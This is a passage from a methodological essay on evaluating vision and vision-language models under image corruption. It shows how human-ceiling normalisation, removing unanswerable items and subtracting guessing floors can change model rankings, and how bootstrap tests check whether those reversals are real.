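Older datasets have answerability labels but lack either matching clean images or ordinary corruptions. VizWiz consists of blind people's photographs and their questions about them, and many of the photographs are blurred or badly framed. According to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026), 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions are unanswerable. The photographs have no clean versions, so nobody can calculate how much of its clean performance a model retains. UNK-VQA starts from ordinary pairs and alters either the question or the image, for example by masking part of the picture. It labels 99,996 pairs and gives a reason for each unanswerable one. *Visual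 Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* uses a balanced sample of 10,000 pairs, and the image lacked the necessary information in 23% of the unanswerable ones. Masking resembles an object blocking the view, but these labels don't apply to blur or noise.

VLM-RobustBench and BENCH-C have no human labels for their corrupted images. Those labels should record people's answers as well as whether they think a question is answerable, because some changes alter the right answer. Mirroring a photograph reverses the answer to a question about what is on the left, which may explain part of the 6.9 points that models lost to horizontal flips on MMBench. Labelling all 133 settings would be expensive, but studying only the largest drops would take far fewer answers. If five people answered each of the 869 MMBench questions from the strongly upsampled images, the roughly 4,300 answers would show how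 much of the 26-to-34-point loss people can avoid.

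## When corrected scores change the ranking of models

People choosing a model from a benchmark usually care more about the order of the scores than about their values. Correcting for lost information can change every score without changing their order, or it can put a different model first. Which happens depends on how much weight the correction gives to each condition and item, and two reasonable corrections can rank different models first.

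### Dividing by the human ceiling

Within one condition, dividing every model's accuracy by the same human ceiling can't change their order. The order can change when researchers average these ratios over several conditions:

corrected score = average over conditions c of a(c) / h(c)

Here a(c) is the model's accuracy in condition c and h(c) is the human ceiling. Each point of accuracy counts in proportion to 1/h(c), so the conditions that people find hardest get the most weight.

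Suppose the ceiling is 0.9 in an easy condition and 0.3 in a hard one. Model X scores 0.80 and 0.12, and model Y scores 0.70 and 0.21.

| Score | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.460 | 0.455 | X |
| Each score divided by its ceiling, then averaged | 0.64 | 0.74 | Y |
| Easy condition only | 0.80 | 0.70 | X |
| Mean score divided by mean ceiling | 0.77 | 0.76 | X |

X ranks first on the plain mean because its ten-point lead in the easy condition is slightly larger than Y's nine-point lead in the hard one. Dividing the scores by the ceilings puts Y ahead, because a point in the hard condition then counts three times as much as a point in the easy one. Y would still lead if the ceilings were much closer together, as long as the ceiling in the hard condition was below 0.81.

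If people can read 90% of the easy images and 30% of the hard ones, and neither model gets an unreadable image right, the last row is each model's accuracy on all the readable images together. This score suits a buyer who expects the same mix of easy and hard readable images as in the test. Dividing within each condition suits a buyer who needs the model to cope equally well with, say, daylight and fog, even if few foggy images are readable. There is less reason to drop the hard condition in this example, because doing so discards readable images on which Y gets 70% right and X only 40%.

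The reweighting becomes extreme when human accuracy is close to chance. With 16 categories, a point of accuracy would then count about 14 times as much as it would where the ceiling is 0.9. Differences on images that nobody can recognize could then decide the ranking. Subtracting the ceiling instead of dividing by it avoids this, because it lowers every model's score by the same amount and so preserves the ranking by plain mean.

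### Removing unanswerable items

Removing unanswerable items can change the ranking of models even within one condition. Suppose 40% of the items are unanswerable. Model M gets 70% of the answerable items and 10% of the unanswerable ones right, while model N gets 66% and 25%. N scores higher on the full test (0.496 to 0.460), but M scores higher once the unanswerable items are removed (0.70 to 0.66).

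Even an imperfect filter can produce this reversal. N leads only if more than 21% of the items in the test are unanswerable, so a filter that keeps every answerable item and removes more than 60% of the unanswerable ones puts M first.

Whether M should rank first depends on how N got its 25%. N may just favor guesses that are often correct. But if it is right across many different answers and does much worse without the images, it is probably using evidence that people missed, and those items should go back in the test.

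Detectors can hardly find vanished objects by guessing, so the correction is less likely to change their order within a condition. If no detector finds any of the vanished objects, ignoring those objects multiplies every detector's recall by the same factor, which is 100/70 when 30 of 100 objects are gone. The order can still change if some detectors find objects that people can't see, or if the score is an average over conditions or object classes that lost different shares of their objects. COCO averages over classes, so the correction would give more weight to classes that lose many objects, probably those with many small ones.

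It is unclear whether corrected scores change the ranking of models in practice. The detection benchmark of Michaelis and colleagues, VLM-RobustBench and the BENCH-C questions of Sui and colleagues have no human labels for their corrupted images, so nobody can yet rerank their models using corrected scores. *MedQ-Deg* and *Modality Fault Lines* do have such labels, but their main results cover only the items that passed the filter. None of these studies ranks the same detectors or vision-language models before and after removing unanswerable items, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere.

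Correcting wrong labels can also change the ranking of models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. They found that with corrected labels, the smaller network ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. This is a break-even point, like the 21% in the example above. Unlike a mislabelled image, however, an unanswerable image has no better label that researchers could give it.

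### Vision-language models and the guessing floor

The BENCH-C results allow a rough test of a different correction, which subtracts the score expected from guessing. Sui and colleagues report clean accuracy, corrupted accuracy and the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy for 13 vision-language models. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest corrupted accuracy and the lowest ratio. Falcon2 is ninth on corrupted accuracy and has the highest ratio. Ranking by the ratio instead of corrupted accuracy reverses the order of 54 of the 78 pairs of models. The reversals come from dividing by each model's own clean accuracy, which favours models with low clean accuracy because they have less accuracy to lose. Answerability plays no part, since both scores use the same items.

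If guessing gets 25% right, then subtracting 25 points from both accuracies before dividing gives retention above the floor. These are the ranks of five of the models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Rank by corrupted accuracy | Rank by plain ratio | Rank above a 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 55.2% | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0% | 53.4% | 2 | 10 | 5 |
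| SAIL-VL | 58.0% | 51.7% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Falcon2 | 44.1% | 40.0% | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Emu3 | 35.2% | 31.1% | 13 | 4 | 13 |

Subtracting the floor reverses the order of 31 of the 78 model pairs in the ranking by plain ratio. Emu3 falls from fourth to last because its clean accuracy is only about ten points above the floor, and corruption lowers it by four points. Qwen2.5-VL rises from last to seventh.

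I assumed a floor of 25%, which would be right for four equally common answers, but each model's real score without images may be higher or lower. With a floor of 20% or 30%, SAIL-VL still comes first, Qwen2.5-VL stays between seventh and ninth, and Emu3 is last or next to last. The main changes in rank therefore hold across this range, though using a separate floor for each model could change the ranking again.

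None of these columns shows which model is least fragile, because some of the questions may have become unanswerable. Sui and colleagues also have their own score, based on the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, and mPLUG-Owl3 ranks first on it. They advise against treating the rank changes they report as a replacement leaderboard.

### Changes of order over the full range of damage

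Shen and colleagues found that the ranking of two ResNet-50 models reversed depending on how accuracy was measured. SIN was trained on images with altered textures, while SIN_IN_IN was trained on both altered and ordinary images and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. SIN is more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images, but SIN_IN_IN has the higher accuracy when averaged evenly over the whole range of visual change.

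Shen and colleagues attribute the reversal to ImageNet-C having almost no Gaussian noise images with a visual change below 0.5. Suppose one network scores 70% below 0.5 and 50% above it, while another scores 85% and 45%. Testing only on the upper half would put the first network ahead by five points, but over the whole range the second would lead by 65% to 60%. This pattern is plausible for SIN_IN_IN because its training ended with ordinary images, which lightly damaged photographs resemble.

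Visual change is measured here with an image quality formula, so the reversal doesn't depend on human answers. It also doesn't show that the ImageNet-C ranking was wrong, because SIN may still be the better choice for someone who expects only heavy noise.

Coverage can also separate models that appear to be tied. Two versions of NoisyMix, another ResNet-50 with special training, have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the newer version is better over the full range.

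Whether the transformer DeiT-B or DeiT-S ranks higher under uniform noise depends on which human comparison researchers use. DeiT-B has the higher HMRI and DeiT-S the higher MRSI, because their accuracy curves cross at a visual change of about 0.8. Human accuracy starts to drop at about the same point. A rule that removed every level beyond that point would discard the range where DeiT-S is better, leaving DeiT-B ahead at every remaining level.

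HMRI by itself rarely changes the order for a single corruption. With the areas defined earlier,

A_m = A_h − L_h + L_m

where A_m and A_h are the average accuracies of the model and people, L_h is the human lead and L_m is the model's lead. All the models share the same A_h, so ranking them by HMRI means ranking them by L_h. The plain average gives the same order unless the models also differ in L_m by enough to matter. In this study, the models' leads over people were mostly tiny. The two scores agree in all six comparisons of ResNet-50 with SIN that Shen and colleagues tabulate, on three corruptions before and after fine-tuning.

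Averaging HMRI over several corruptions brings back the weighting by human ceilings, but the effect should be small. For the three corruptions with enough published figures, average human accuracy is between 81% and 84%, so the weights differ by less than 4% and only models that were already almost tied would change places.

Scoring stability instead of accuracy has a larger effect on the ranking. Under median blur, ResNet-50 is slightly more accurate than SIN (0.532 against 0.522), but SIN gives the same answer before and after corruption more often (0.605 against 0.573). The same reversal occurs under frost. A model can be stable because it repeats its mistakes, so higher stability doesn't make SIN the better classifier.

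### Similarity to human mistakes

Xu and colleagues ranked models by how closely the models' mistakes resemble human mistakes, not by accuracy. The order of whole families of models in this ranking depends on how hard people found the images.

Xu and colleagues tested 31 convolutional networks (which build up an image from small local patterns), vision transformers, and vision-language models. For each model, they averaged its error consistency with people and its misclassification agreement, which measures whether the model and people give the same wrong answer when both fail. They then divided this average by the same average for pairs of people, and averaged the ratios across distortion types, using one representative condition for each.

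Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did in moderately hard conditions, but less in harder ones. Both differences were significant at the 1% level. Vision-language models beat the transformers in the moderate conditions and were about level with them in the harder ones.

Xu and colleagues rank convolutional networks and transformers in the opposite order in their introduction. Their detailed results, abstract and discussion all support the order given here, so the introduction is probably mistaken.

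Differences in accuracy may explain part of the reversal, because a model can look less human just by making fewer mistakes. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that error consistency can't be high when two observers have very different accuracies. If people get 80% of the images right and a model gets 95%, they must disagree on at least 15%, and error consistency can't exceed 0.35, whereas a model that also gets 80% right could reach 1.

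That could have hurt the transformers in the moderate conditions, since they are typically more accurate than convolutional networks on images with little or no damage. In the harder conditions, convolutional networks could have scored as less similar to people because their accuracy fell too far below people's. Klein and colleagues recommend removing this effect by comparing models with people on images that people get right about half the time. Misclassification agreement avoids the problem by using only images that both observers get wrong, but there are few of these when accuracy is high.

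Dividing by human agreement also matters, because it gives more weight to conditions where people agree less with one another. The family labels are also slightly imprecise, since Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the nine vision transformers.

None of this helps someone who wants the model with the fewest avoidable errors. In the moderate conditions, the transformers made the least human-like mistakes, though their accuracy was often high.

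### Checking whether a reversal is real

Two models may swap ranks only because the test set is small. Klein and colleagues used a bootstrap to check how stable rankings are. This method randomly resamples the original test set with replacement and recalculates the scores each time. They applied it to the 2021 human data that Xu and colleagues also used, and ranked 52 models by their error consistency with people. People were clearly more consistent with one another than models were with people, but every model's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

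They also compared the original ranking with 10,000 resampled ones using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average tau was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. (Klein and colleagues put this share at 88%, which doesn't follow from their definition of tau.) With 52 models, the other 6% is about 80 pairs. If a corrected ranking had a tau of about 0.9 with the original, the change could easily be noise.

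Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how closely vision models resemble the brain and human behaviour, uses the same human data. It divides a model's error consistency with humans in each condition by the error consistency between humans. Klein and colleagues undid that division and estimated confidence intervals for the raw values. Based on these intervals, any of the top ten models could have ranked second. The intervals are approximate because Klein and colleagues didn't have the models' individual answers.

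Accuracy is less noisy than error consistency, so rankings by accuracy should be more stable, but filtering makes them less stable by shrinking the test. Li and colleagues chose the size of LAION-C so that a 3% difference between models would be statistically significant. One of its conditions has 4,368 images. If two models near 50% accuracy make independent errors on those images, the margin of error for the gap between them is about two points. A filter that kept 30% of the images would nearly double the margin, to about four points.

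Across nine models trained on the same collection of web images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with about 10% on other common benchmarks of unfamiliar images. Because the scores are more spread out on LAION-C, the same amount of noise would disturb its ranking less.

To test a reversal between two particular models, researchers can use a paired bootstrap that also resamples the people who judged the images:

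1. Draw original photographs at random with replacement, and keep all the corrupted copies of a photograph together. The copies aren't independent evidence.
2. Draw raters with replacement in the same way, keep each rater's answers together, and use them to recalculate the human ceilings or decide again which items are answerable.
3. Calculate the plain gap and the corrected gap between the two models from the same draw.
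4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of each gap.

The reversal is convincing if the intervals for the plain gap and the corrected gap lie entirely on opposite sides of zero. If either interval includes zero, the data are also consistent with a tie on that score.

Pairing matters because two models tend to fail on many of the same items. Suppose the test of M and N has 1,000 items, of which 600 are answerable. M alone is right on 12% of the answerable items and N alone on 8%, so M leads by four points. The paired 95% interval for this lead is roughly 0.4 to 7.6 points. If we treated the models' errors as independent, the interval would widen to about −1.3 to 9.3, and M's lead might look like noise. On the full test, N leads by 3.6 points, with an interval of about 0.6 to 6.6 if the models' successes on the unanswerable items are unrelated. A thousand items are just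 enough to support this reversal. With 500 items, both intervals would include zero.

These intervals treat the answerability labels as fixed. Resampling the raters would usually widen the interval for M's lead, perhaps enough to include zero. A bootstrap also can't correct for a very small panel, because five raters are too few to show how much a different five would have disagreed with them. Nor does it measure whether retraining either model from a different random start would change the order. Testing that requires several trained copies of each model.

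When there are many models, Kendall's tau between the plain and corrected rankings summarizes how much the correction changes the order. Comparing it with the tau between resampled versions of the plain ranking shows whether the correction changes the order more than resampling does. If it doesn't, the correction hasn't revealed a difference. Tau weights all pairs of models equally, so researchers should report a change in first place separately.

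A reversal that passes these tests may still depend on the answerability threshold, so researchers should repeat the ranking at several thresholds, such as 50%, 70% and 90% of people answering correctly. If the lead changes between two thresholds, they should report where it changes and how many items remain at the thresholds on either side.
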